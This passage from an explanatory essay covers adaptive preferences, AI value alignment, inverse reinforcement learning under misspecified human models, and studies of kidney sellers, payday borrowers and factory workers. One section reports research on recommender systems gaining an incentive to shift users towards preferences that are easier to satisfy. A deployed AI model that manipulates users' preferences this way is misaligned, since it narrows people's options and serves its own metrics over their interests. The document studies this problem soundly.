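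Barnes suggests distrusting a preference only if it clashes with the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. This test probably gives the right answer for a woman whose partner beats her. Begon objects that women who have absorbed more ordinary sexism may feel no distress, and that people often feel stress and fear in lives they prefer on the whole. Distress is a good reason to examine a preference more closely, but a lack of distress doesn't show that the preference can be trusted.

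Begon would answer part of Barnes's worry by describing what people are owed in more general terms. If the standard is being able to get around, a paraplegic man who doesn't care about walking isn't rejecting anything he is owed. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) goes further and argues that philosophers have put too much weight on adaptation itself. This seems right about the asbestos worker. His lungs would be at the same risk if he had grown up in a city full of jobs, and a friend would worry about him then too. His history matters mainly because it makes him more likely to choose differently after living with other options.

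### How ordinary people judge such a case

Philosophers disagree about whether a woman who accepts abuse from her partner is irrational, lacks autonomy, or is responding soundly to her options. *Adaptive Preferences* (Chakrabarty, Eskins and colleagues, 2024) surveyed lay opinion. Participants read about a woman who endures domestic violence, then judged her attitudes, the right course of action and who was to blame. The researchers varied the story's cultural setting to see whether it affected the answers.

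Participants often attributed adaptive attitudes to the woman, but tended to regard them as rational, free and true to her identity. Some tended to blame her. Judgements varied with participants' gender and political orientation, but not with the cultural setting.

The survey suggests that Khader's view of such women is closer to common opinion than the view that they are cognitively deficient. It can't show which view is correct, because respondents knew the woman only from a short description. It also gives a reason not to treat a small panel's labels of "free" or "adapted" as facts, since a panel with different politics might label the same choices differently.

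### Three men who turn down the same course

A college near the asbestos worker's town offers a free six-month course for electricians. Tom, Luis and Peter, who all strip asbestos, turn down the course, and the college records their refusals identically.

Tom wants to be an electrician but can't go six months without wages. He has made a strategic concession, and his preference hasn't adapted. Luis wanted to be an electrician when he was young, but he is now resigned and says electrician courses aren't for people like him. Peter also once wanted to leave his job, but after visiting the college and talking to electricians, he decided he would rather make old schools safe with a crew he likes. He endorses this change in his values.

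| Evidence | Tom: strategic concession | Luis: resignation | Peter: endorsed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he says he would choose if the course paid a wage | The course | His present job, since the course is "not for people like me" | His present job, for what he likes about it |
| What he does when it starts paying a wage | Enrols | Probably refuses at first | Refuses |
| What he does after a trial week and time with electricians from his town | Stays on the course | May change his mind | Still refuses |
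| What he says about how he came to want this | He has wanted the course all along | He has no other reason, or begins to doubt the one he gave | He gives reasons that would hold if the course had always been open |

Correcting the choice set is enough for Tom, because he could never afford the course, but it isn't enough for Luis. A designer who recorded a settled preference after Luis refused one paid offer would be stopping too early. Begon argues that people whose values have shifted may need to see why an option could be worth having, and to see themselves as people who could take it, before it is a real option for them.

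Luis might still refuse after all of this, say he is glad to be a man who knows his place, and give consistent reasons. Pettigrew and Enoch agree that such endorsement doesn't settle the matter. The gay man in the religious community might prefer women, prefer being someone who prefers women, and so on at every level, because the pressure that changed his first preference also changed the others.

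Enoch therefore looks instead at how a preference formed. He holds that choices based on an adaptive preference are not fully autonomous if injustice produced the preference. Pettigrew replies with the example of a gay man in a violently homophobic society who values self-sufficiency. He joins an activist group only because he can't end the attacks and police intimidation alone, and he puts up with its meetings. Over the years, collective work becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose it even if he could succeed by himself. Oppression caused this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that choices based on it are less than fully autonomous.

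Pettigrew also sees a threat of circularity. A society might offer women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and its members might grow up wanting the roles on offer. Whether that society is oppressive depends partly on whether their preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but under Enoch's criterion, whether the preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. So records of Luis's history and of his endorsement are both worth having, but the designer still has to make the decision.

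### Learning systems and changing preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) objects to building AI systems that follow revealed preferences, because people want things that harm them and want to control or hurt others. He also objects that preferences are adaptive. People who have had few opportunities may want less because they mistakenly believe they can't hope for more, and a system that learns from their choices would act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination.

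One alternative is to follow the preferences a person would have if they were rational and well informed. This would help if Luis were merely mistaken about what electricians earn. But Gabriel points out that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a self-destructive one. He sees more promise in aligning AI with people's interests, such as health, education and a sense of self-worth, though he thinks we would still have to decide how to weigh one person's interests against another's. The objection to Nussbaum's list also applies here, since somebody has to decide what counts as an interest.

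Gabriel worries about preferences that society has already shaped, but a system in regular use can shape them further. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research on how recommender systems can gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. A job site that earned a fee for each acceptance might show Luis only asbestos work, and its figures would improve as he stopped looking for anything else.

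In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a formal model of this problem, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an action earns a reward and leads to a new situation, but the reward function, the rule for calculating rewards, stays fixed. In Carroll's version the reward function is part of the situation, so an action can change what the person will value next. Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain in *Constructive Alignment* that this shows existing methods already implicitly favour a person's preferences at particular times. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences that people reveal in demonstrations, RLHF favours later judgements, made after the interaction, and recommender systems typically favour whatever engages people now.

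Carroll and colleagues also examined a cautious rule that avoids choosing which moment's preferences to use. A system may follow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. If a policy of sending Luis advertisements for electricians' courses is worth 3 by the standards he had at 20 but −1 by his current standards, the rule forbids it. Doing nothing always passes because it is as good as itself, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule would often recommend it in practice. If it did so for Luis, he would stay where the lack of options put him.

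Kanwal and Tran propose modelling the whole path of a person's preferences. In their notation, the next state of affairs follows a probability distribution

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences and b their beliefs. The system's action is a, and m is the way it presents information and options. Marked symbols are values one step later. θ has several layers, from passing wants and practical goals to identity and abstract values. The system should improve the person's well-being along the whole path, subject to constraints. One limits conflict between the layers. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not much regret the path when judging it by their final preferences.

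The proposal is a sketch, and those two constraints share the weakness Pettigrew identified in endorsement. If Luis became completely resigned, his wants, goals and identity would agree, and he would look back without regret. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs. This limit could stop a job site from making Luis resigned, but it wouldn't help an adviser decide what to do if his town had already made him resigned.

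### Why giving current choices less weight doesn't recover earlier preferences

A designer who distrusts Luis's current choices might simply count them for less. A small model shows why this can't reveal what he wanted before he adapted. Let p be how much more he wants to be an electrician than to strip asbestos, and let s be the level at which p would settle if he adapted completely. Suppose that every five years he closes half of the remaining gap:

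new p = p + ½(s − p)

With s at −2 and p at 6 when he is 20, p falls to 2 at age 25, 0 at 30 and −1 at 35. A system meets him at 35 and observes ten choices, which on average show his preference correctly as −1. It began with a guess of 0, to which it gave the weight of one observation. If each choice counts for a fraction w of an observation, the estimate is

(0 + 10w × (−1)) / (1 + 10w)

| Weight on each choice, w | Estimate of p |
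|---|---|
| 1 | −0.91 |
| 0.5 | −0.83 |
| 0.1 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0 |

Giving Luis's choices less weight moves the estimate away from what he wants now and towards the system's starting estimate. No choice of weight brings it close to 6. The designer could set the starting estimate to 6 and ignore his choices, but then the answer would come entirely from her.

She could also run the rule backwards. The gap between p and s halved three times, so she multiplies the present gap by 8. That gives −2 + 8 × 1 = 6, which is correct, but only because she knew s and the speed of adaptation exactly. If she thought s was −1.5, she would get 2.5. A man who had mildly preferred asbestos work all his life, with p at −1 throughout, would make the same choices at 35 as Luis does, so she needs evidence about their pasts to tell them apart.

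Even if she recovered the 6, it might not be the better guide, because the same equation also describes someone learning from experience. If s is what a job is really worth to a man once he knows it well, each step makes his preference more accurate, and the preference he had at 20 was the least informed. People who become disabled may have dreaded it beforehand and later find their lives good. A system that restored their earlier preference would replace a judgement based on living with a disability with a guess made beforehand. Luis's wish to be an electrician may also have been a guess, since at 20 he had never done the work and had spent his whole life in a town that offered him one job.

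## Finding evidence beyond the choice itself

It is hard to infer what people want from their choices alone, even if their wants have never changed, because choices depend on both what people want and how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour is enough to separate the two.

### Why behaviour can't separate wants from ways of deciding

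Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which stands for what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all their biases and mistakes. Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy π, a complete list of what they do in every situation:

p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly and only has to work back to p and R. But many pairs give the same π. Suppose the asbestos worker takes the asbestos job when the alternative is hunger, and the warehouse job whenever it is open. All of these explanations fit:

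| What he wants | How he decides |
|---|---|
| Food and healthy lungs | He aims for what he wants, but gives tonight's meal too much weight |
| Hunger and damaged lungs | He aims for the opposite of what he wants, with the same bias |
| Nothing | He would do the same things whatever he wanted |
| To do exactly what he does in each situation | He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
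| To avoid exactly what he does in each situation | He always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Each explanation predicts everything he will ever do, so watching him for longer or in new places can't rule any of them out.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that the rule fails here:

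1. Any explanation that fits can generate π, so none can be much simpler than π itself.
2. A programmer who has π can write the three explanations at the bottom of the table in a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. The sensible explanation at the top has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and seems to do so more for chocolate than for wine. These details make the explanation longer.
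4. Reversing both the wants and the way of deciding adds only two minus signs, so the man who wants damaged lungs is about as simple as the man who wants healthy ones.

The third step is a conjecture, which they support with evidence but don't prove. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

Nobody seriously believes that the worker wants damaged lungs, but he might not mind dust much, or he might mind it a lot and have been too hungry to think about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as deciding well, and that observation alone can't supply them. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them.

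The worker's answers to questions are behaviour too, so the proof still applies to them. Asking him helps because an assumption about when people answer honestly may be easier to defend than one about how they choose when hungry. In the earlier example, a man with no safe job available accepted a dangerous one, and the system then put the probability that he hardly minded danger at 50.5 per cent. Suppose he now says he minds it a lot. If the designer assumes that 80 per cent of men who mind danger would say this, as would 30 per cent of men who hardly mind it, the probability falls to 28 per cent. If she assumes that both kinds of men give interviewers the same answer, it stays at 50.5 per cent. She could check the assumption by seeing what men who gave this answer did once they had a choice.

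### How wrong the model of the person can be

In practice, designers assume one planner, such as the Boltzmann choice model, and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from the assumed model are harmless when data are unlimited. No departure is harmless if the model assumes that people always choose optimally. With the Boltzmann model, the system can have the wrong value of β, the rationality parameter, and still rank all courses of action correctly, provided that one value applies to the person in every situation.

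The Boltzmann model also identifies the best course of action correctly if the person takes every action some of the time and the best one most often. So hunger before payday is a serious problem if it usually pushes a worker into the worse option, but not if it merely makes his choices noisier. In the noisier case, the system can still identify his best option but may rank the others wrongly.

None of the standard models is reliable if it assumes the wrong discount rate (how much less a reward counts when it comes later) or is wrong about what each action leads to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how large the resulting errors can be. On their scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all courses of action identically, and 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. If the assumed discount rate is even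 slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the error will be below 0.5.

A simple example shows how a tiny mistake can matter so much. Suppose an analyst assumes that a man values next year's rewards at 94 per cent of this year's. She could add to his reward function a reward of 940 for entering a job and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it a year later. Under her assumption the two cancel, so her predictions don't change and she can't detect from the data that the addition is wrong. If the true figure is 95 per cent, they add up to a penalty of 10. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, the penalty would be 10,000, which could outweigh everything he cares about.

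Real people's values probably don't contain enormous payments that cancel out, and Skalse and Abate note that ruling out such reward functions in advance might soften their results. But ordinary mistakes about discounting also matter for dangerous work. If each year of delay takes 5 per cent off the weight a man gives to a disease, one expected in twenty years counts for 36 per cent of its full weight. At 10 per cent a year, it counts for 12 per cent. An analyst who assumed a rate of 5 per cent when the man's rate was 10 per cent would conclude that he minded the disease a third as much as he does.

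Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also prove that a slightly wrong model can lead to a very large error, but their proof has the person depart from the model at exactly the actions that end up in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under milder conditions they prove that

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × D

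D measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the situations the person meets, and is 0 if they are identical. The number c measures how strongly choices respond to values. The bound requires that only one set of values fits the data best, and that c is above 0 for every set of values considered (a condition called strong log-concavity). Roughly, this condition means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better.

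Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and small errors in the model produced small errors in the inferred values. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The system's estimate of the pad's location became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the way these people really played. But the system had only one value to infer, and the researchers already knew what it was.

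Skalse and Abate object that the conditions for the bound are too convenient. In most real problems, many reward functions fit the data equally well, and Hong and colleagues don't show that log-concavity usually holds. Skalse and Abate also reject squared error as a measure, because two reward functions can be numerically close yet rank everything in opposite orders.

Pressure weakens the bound further by making c small. For the man whose dislike of danger, d, lies between 1 and 6, 2/c is about 113 if a safe job is available. If his only alternative is no job, he accepts the dangerous one almost regardless of d, and 2/c is about 16,000. Because of the range of d, the squared error can't exceed 25, so the bound is useful only if D is below 0.22 when a safe job is available, or below 0.0015 when the alternative is no job. Improving the model of how people decide therefore helps most with people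 who had real alternatives.

### Checking for missing information

A person may also seem irrational because the records leave out something they knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors are nearly optimal, and estimate how much information would have to be missing for that to be true:

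1. The algorithm fits one reward function to all the recorded decisions, in the usual way.
2. It freezes that function.
3. For each episode, such as one patient's stay in hospital, it looks for the smallest adjustment to the rewards that makes the decisions look nearly optimal.
4. The average size of the adjustments indicates how much relevant information is missing, and their location shows which decisions it affected.

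In simulations where travellers turned left or right for reasons hidden from the algorithm, the average adjustment was 1.2 with one hidden reason and 2.7 with two independent ones. Benac and colleagues then used real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The average adjustment was 13.7 when the algorithm was given only the time of each decision, 13.6 when it was also given measurements that predicted little, and 5.6 when it was given everything on record. The adjusted model matched about 90 per cent of the clinicians' decisions in all three cases. A designer should therefore look at how large the adjustments are, since a good fit afterwards is almost guaranteed.

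This is a useful sensitivity check for pressured choices, although Benac and colleagues have not tried it on any. If a worker accepts asbestos work in March and refuses it in June, a large adjustment for March is a reason to find out what was different then, but the method can't identify the difference. The analyst also has to assume that people choose well, and so would mistake a decision made in panic for one made for a good but unrecorded reason.

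This method can also miss pressure that everyone shares. If every worker in the dataset was hungry, the first step would fit a general taste for dangerous work, leaving little for the adjustments to explain. A small adjustment is reassuring only if the data include people or months without that pressure.

### Asking people afterwards

People learn things about a choice by living with it. Goyal, Mehta and colleagues (2002), in *Economic and health consequences of selling a kidney in India*, surveyed 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney, on average six years earlier. Ninety-six per cent had sold to pay off debts.

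One of the researchers, Ashwini Sehgal, describes the survey in Frontline's *Sellers and losers*. The team used newspaper articles and information from transplant professionals to find neighbourhoods where sellers lived, went door to door, and asked each seller for the names of others. Most of the sellers were labourers or street vendors, and 71 per cent were women. Middlemen and clinics had promised them an average of 65,000 rupees but paid 50,000.

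| | At the time of the sale | At the time of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average family income per year | 30,000 rupees | 20,000 rupees |
| Sellers below the poverty line | 54% | 71% |
| Still in debt, among the 292 who sold to pay debts | – | 74% |

Of the sellers, 86 per cent also said their health had got worse, and 79 per cent would not recommend selling a kidney. These answers are good evidence against the idea that selling was worth it to them, but they don't show how much of the harm came from the sale. An observer who saw only the sales might have concluded that selling was worth it to these people, or that they valued a kidney at less than 50,000 rupees.

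The survey compared the sellers with their own past and had no comparison group of similar debtors who kept both kidneys. If such debtors' incomes had also fallen, from 30,000 rupees to 22,000, the sale would explain only 2,000 of the sellers' loss of 10,000. If those incomes had instead risen to 33,000, the sale would have cost the sellers 13,000. Either is possible, because people often sell at their lowest point and might have recovered anyway, while an illness that put a family into debt might have kept reducing its income. The team interviewed each seller only once, so figures for earlier income probably depended on memory. A door-to-door search would also tend to miss sellers who had done well and moved away.

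Sehgal argues that people would be unlikely to sell if they were better informed about the likely outcome. The 79 per cent does suggest this, but the question was about advice to others. A woman might warn her neighbours against selling and still believe that she had no alternative herself. Hindsight can also make a reasonable gamble look foolish because it failed. It can work in the other direction too, if someone comes to terms with a loss that she can't undo. An interviewer can separate some of these possibilities by asking more specific questions:

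| Question | What the answer helps to show |
|---|---|
| With the same debts, and knowing only what you knew then, would you sell again? | Whether she still endorses the decision she made |
| With the same debts, but knowing what you know now? | How much depended on poor information |
| If someone had cancelled your debts, would you have sold at that price? | How much depended on need |
| Did anyone else want you to sell? | Whose preference the sale reflects |

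The last question matters because husbands had forced at least some of the women to sell, according to *Selling a Kidney to Escape Desperate Poverty Does Not Succeed* (2002). Later research, reported by Medical Xpress (2024), also found pressure from families. Some men sold to raise money for a dowry, and some women sold because their families expected the men to do physical labour. If a woman sold because her husband forced her, the sale is mostly evidence about his values, though her regret is still evidence about her own.

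### Asking people to predict and to pay

An analyst can avoid hindsight by asking people what they expect before they know the outcome. Allcott, Kim and colleagues did this with payday loan borrowers in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2021). These loans are small and typically fall due on the borrower's next payday. A typical loan costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, or 391 per cent a year, and most borrowers soon take out another. Critics say the loans trap people in debt, while defenders say people accept the price because they badly need the money.

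From January to March 2019, the researchers surveyed customers at 41 of one lender's shops in Indiana. They asked customers how likely they were to take out another payday loan within eight weeks, then checked a database of all payday loans in the state. On average, borrowers put the chance at 70 per cent. Of those who were offered no reward for staying out of debt, 74 per cent borrowed again. A panel of 103 experts had expected borrowers to underestimate the chance by 30 percentage points. Only the least experienced quarter, who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, were far off, by 20 points.

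Most borrowers, then, are not borrowing repeatedly because they fail to see it coming. They may still wish they did it less. To find out, Allcott and colleagues described a reward of $100 for avoiding payday loans for eight weeks, and asked how much guaranteed money people would accept instead. A few randomly chosen people received what they had picked, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers interpreted the answers as follows:

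1. Suppose a borrower expects the reward to reduce her chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent.
2. The reward is equivalent to a guaranteed $100 together with an extra charge of $100 if she borrows.
3. The charge costs her about $60, which is $100 multiplied by the average of 70 and 50 per cent.
4. If she is happy with how she will choose in future, the reward is therefore worth about $40 to her.
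5. If she values it at more than $40, she wants to change how she will choose.

On average, borrowers valued the $100 reward for managing without a loan 30 per cent more than this calculation implies for someone who is happy with her future choices and indifferent to risk. Their answers to another question showed that they disliked risk, which should have lowered their valuations. Need probably doesn't explain the difference either, because the people who earned the reward were likely to need it less than the others.

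The valuations suggest that many payday borrowers want to borrow less in future than they expect to. An analyst who saw only the loans would conclude that they are content to keep borrowing at 391 per cent interest. The valuations don't show that a borrower would be better off without today's loan, and in the researchers' model a ban on payday loans makes borrowers worse off.

Of the 13,191 people who took out loans on survey days, only 2,122 completed the survey and 1,205 gave valid answers, although they resembled the other customers in the characteristics the researchers could observe. An accurate average can also hide individual errors in opposite directions. When asked about the past, 36 per cent said they had borrowed more often than they expected, and 25 per cent less often. Payday borrowers must also show proof of income, so the study leaves out people who have none and may be under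 the most pressure.

### Giving people better options

The payday borrowers made their predictions and valuations while still short of money. Blattman and Dercon (2016), in *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies*, went further by changing people's options. They worked with five firms in Ethiopia that were hiring in large batches: a water bottler, a vegetable farm, a flower farm, a shoe manufacturer and a clothing factory. Nearly 1,000 people had applied for entry-level jobs, most of them young women who were out of work. The researchers randomly gave about a third of them a job offer, a third nothing, and a third a $300 grant with five days of business training.

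All of them had applied for industrial work, so an observer might have expected those with an offer to stay. Almost a third quit in the first month and 77 per cent within a year, often before they had found anything else. They described the jobs as difficult, badly paid and hazardous. After a year, the groups compared as follows:

| Group | Share in industrial work |
|---|---|
| Job offer | 32% |
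| Nothing | 20% |
| Grant and training | 9% |

In the job-offer group, 7.3 per cent of people reported great difficulty with simple daily activities, compared with 4 per cent in the group that received nothing. The job offer didn't raise incomes. The grant and training raised earnings by a third, though this was only about $1 a week.

Because Blattman and Dercon assigned people at random, they had the comparison group that the kidney survey lacked. By applying, people showed that they preferred industrial work to their other options at the time, but many chose differently once they had the money to work for themselves. Ignorance of the dangers explains only part of this, since applicants seem to have understood the health risks at least partly, and many told interviewers that they used the jobs to get through a bad period or a spell of unemployment.

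The experiment can't show which part of the help made the difference. The grant reduced people's need for money and made it possible to start a business, while the training may have encouraged them to want one. A difference between groups also doesn't reveal any one person's values. The 9 per cent could include people who liked factory work and people whose businesses had failed. The health figures are self-reported, the results cover one year and five firms, and some people might return to the factories if their businesses ran out of money.

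### An order for seeking evidence

A designer who doubts that a choice reflects someone's values can start with the evidence that is easiest to gather and stop when more evidence would not change what the system does.

1. **Ask the person.** The designer should ask what they would choose with the bills paid, and what they expect to do next. An interviewer should talk to them away from anyone who might be applying pressure, such as an employer or a husband.
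2. **Observe them after relief.** If the debt is paid off or another employer starts hiring, the designer can see whether the person chooses differently. Comparing someone with their earlier self avoids differences in taste between people, but other things may have changed too, and a person as resigned as Luis may need more than one chance.
3. **Compare similar people with better options.** The difference in options should come from something unrelated to what people want. Asbestos workers in a town where the warehouse happened to stay open would be a good comparison. Workers who moved away to find a warehouse job would not, because they may have minded the dust more to begin with.
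4. **Run an experiment.** Randomly giving some people money, information or another option provides the best evidence of what the pressure was doing, but it is slow and expensive, and the answer is about groups. A designer should only relieve pressure in this way, never create it. A fair opportunity arises when a programme has too little money to help everyone who qualifies.

If the asbestos worker says he would move to the warehouse for the same pay, and does so when it reopens, an experiment would add little. If he says he would move but then stays, he may have told the interviewer what he thought she wanted to hear, or found a new reason to stay. The designer should ask him why before paying for a larger study.

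## Excluding, down-weighting or reinterpreting a choice

A bakery lets 100 new workers choose between a night shift, paid in cash every morning, and a day shift at the same wage, paid at the end of the month. Sixty of the workers have savings, and 18 of them choose nights. The other 40 owe rent and could lose their homes within days, and 32 of them choose nights. The bakery is about to set up a fund to pay off new workers' overdue rent. How many of these 100 would choose nights if nobody faced eviction?

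Suppose the answer is 36. The 18 workers with savings would choose as before, and 18 of the 40 others would still want nights, perhaps because they look after children or parents during the day. An analyst who has only the recorded choices could pool them all, or she could exclude, down-weight or reinterpret the 40 pressured ones. Reinterpreting them means counting them in full but modelling them as choices people made while facing eviction.

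| Treatment of the 40 pressured choices | Calculation | Share choosing nights |
|---|---|---|
| Pool them with the rest | (18 + 32) / 100 | 50% |
| Give each half weight | (18 + 16) / 80 | 42.5% |
| Exclude them | 18 / 60 | 30% |
| Reinterpret them, using the rate without arrears | (18 + 18) / 100 | 36% |

Reinterpretation performs best here because the last row includes the relieved rate, the 45 per cent of indebted workers who would choose nights if their arrears were cleared. That figure has to come from outside the recorded choices, for example from following workers whose debts someone has paid. Hypothetical questions can also help. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses people's answers about imagined scenarios to control for unrecorded differences between them when analysing their real choices.

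### Deciding which choices merit deference

The best-developed framework for exclusion comes from two economists, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, who wanted to do welfare analysis for people whose choices conflict. It has two steps:

1. The analyst decides which of a person's choices merit deference.
2. Among those choices, she ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

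If the remaining choices still conflict, some pairs of options stay unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking is never circular and that it ranks as many pairs as possible without contradicting a choice the analyst has kept.

Suppose a woman would sell her coat for as little as 5 when she is starving, but for no less than 40 otherwise. At prices between 5 and 40, she sells only if she is starving, so an analyst who counts both choices can't rank the coat against the money. The analyst can conclude only that the coat is worth between 5 and 40 to her. If the analyst excludes the sale made while starving, the estimate is exactly 40.

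Excluding choices can narrow such a range but never widen it, so an analyst who wants a precise answer will be tempted to exclude too many. Bernheim and Rangel ask the analyst to give reasons for each exclusion, and suggest that anyone who doubts those reasons should check how the conclusions change when the excluded choices are restored.

They would probably see no conflict in the coat example. In their framework, choices conflict when they depend on something that doesn't matter to the person's welfare, such as the order of a list. Hunger does matter, and they treat it as part of the outcome. Having a coat while starving and having one while fed are then different outcomes, worth 5 and 40. Someone looking after the coat while its owner starves should accept 10 for it if there is no other way to feed her. A laundry that loses the coat after she has found work owes her 40.

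A choice made while hungry is weaker evidence of what a person values if the hunger ends before the consequences arrive. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim discusses a man who orders lunch a week ahead and picks a different meal depending on whether he is hungry when he orders. Today's hunger has no bearing on next week's lunch, so Bernheim treats the time of ordering as only a feature of how the man chose. When a worker signs a two-year contract because he has no food tonight, his hunger is a good reason to value the first week's pay highly, but it has much less to do with the conditions he will work under in the second year.

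### Why a choice at gunpoint is not a mistake

The obvious reason to exclude a choice is that the person made a mistake. It is circular to define a mistake as a choice that goes against someone's true preferences, as economists often do, if they also infer those preferences from choices. Bernheim avoids this by defining a mistake as a choice where the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available, and would choose another available option when they don't misunderstand.

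American visitors to London who look left and step in front of a bus meet both conditions, because they think the road is clear and would wait if they saw the bus. Regret alone is not enough for Bernheim, because people can regret a choice they fully understood. If the asbestos worker says "I wish I had never taken that job", he may just see things differently now, but he identifies a misunderstanding if he says "I thought the masks were coming on Monday".

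An analyst can also test for misunderstanding directly. Bernheim gives the example of a $10 investment that grows by 6 per cent a day for 15 days, and another that pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth the same. If someone would pay more for one than the other, and fails a test on compound interest, the analyst has grounds to exclude their choices about the first investment and keep those about the second. An analyst could test a lender's customers in a similar way, by describing the same loan once by its interest rate and once by the total they would have to repay.

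A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint passes any such test. He knows his options are to lose the wallet or be shot, and he would choose the same way if someone explained them again. On Bernheim's definition he has made no mistake, and his choice merits deference. Deferring to it does no harm if the analyst describes the options in full. He ranks being alive without his wallet above being shot, and a bystander who had to decide for him should hand it over too. The analyst goes wrong only by recording the choice as "gave away his wallet" and applying it to a day when nobody is threatening the man.

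Excluding a well-understood choice therefore requires another reason. The choice may be irrelevant, since a system that will never have to choose between a wallet and a life doesn't need to learn from a robbery victim's decision. Or the person may have had only one option, in which case the analyst loses no information by dropping the choice. A designer might also refuse on moral grounds to build a product from records of forced labour, which can be a good reason to exclude them even if they are good evidence.

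### Whose choices exclusion removes

At the bakery, the choices of the workers in arrears and those of the savers differ by 50 percentage points. The threat of eviction accounts for 35 of those points, and other differences, such as caring for relatives by day, account for 15. If the analyst excludes the 40 workers in arrears and applies the savers' figure of 30 per cent to everyone, she removes both effects and wrongly assumes that these workers would choose like the savers if their debts were cleared. The bakery would then plan too few night shifts, and the workers most likely to miss out would be those whose choices she excluded. Since people under severe pressure are often poor, a general policy of excluding pressured choices would produce a system based mainly on what people with savings want.

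Bernheim and Rangel suggest replacing excluded choices with those of similar people whose decisions are not suspect. This works only if the two groups are similar, and the bakery's savers differ from the people whose choices were excluded.

The analyst also can't rely on workers who choose the same way with and without arrears to represent the whole group. Suppose the threat of eviction only pushes people towards nights. Then 45 per cent of the indebted workers would choose nights either way, 20 per cent would choose days either way, and 35 per cent would switch. Among those who don't switch, 69 per cent want nights, compared with 45 per cent of the whole group. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies the same problem with automatic enrolment in pension plans. It concludes that inferring a whole population's preferences requires understanding how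 those preferences relate to people's sensitivity to the way a choice is presented.

Inverse-probability weighting can repair the damage from exclusion if some of the indebted workers chose without pressure. Suppose a charity had cleared the arrears of 20 of the 40, picked at random, before they chose a shift, and 9 of the 20 chose nights. The analyst excludes the 20 workers still in arrears and then proceeds as follows:

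1. She works out the probability that each kind of worker stays in the data. It is 1 for savers and ½ for the workers who started out in arrears.
2. She gives each remaining worker a weight of 1 divided by that probability, so savers count once and the relieved workers count twice.
3. She takes the weighted average, (18 + 2 × 9) / (60 + 2 × 20), which is 36 per cent.

Without the weights she would have got 27/80, or about 34 per cent.

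The method fails if the charity helped nobody, because no weight can represent a group that is missing from the data. It is also unreliable if the charity helped only a few. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a standard measure of how much information a weighted sample contains. With 20 relieved workers, it is about 71. With 2, each representing 20 people, it falls to about 12, even though the data still include all 60 savers.

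The weights must also account for whatever made people drop out. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of language models' written reasoning that keep only the problems a model answered correctly. The researchers weighted each of these problems by the inverse of its probability of being answered correctly, estimated from its number of steps. Measured against the true figure for all problems, this removed only 23 per cent of the error, or 34 per cent with a more flexible estimate of the probability. Similarly, if the charity had helped the workers who asked most persistently, weights based on arrears alone would not make those workers representative.

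Weighting also doesn't correct choices that pressure has changed. If the bakery had lost the records of half the indebted workers at random, and the other half were still in arrears, doubling the weight of the remaining records would only return the estimate to 50 per cent, which is wrong. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a method with a similar limit. It corrects for selection when a reward model is trained on users' actions, such as copying an answer, but it assumes that a user who copies an answer likes it.

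### What a smaller weight changes

Down-weighting looks like a sensible compromise between trusting a choice and throwing it away. An analyst who fits a choice model normally looks for the values that maximise the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each observed choice. To down-weight, she multiplies each term by a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1:

ℓ(V) = Σ wᵢ · log P(cᵢ | Cᵢ, V)

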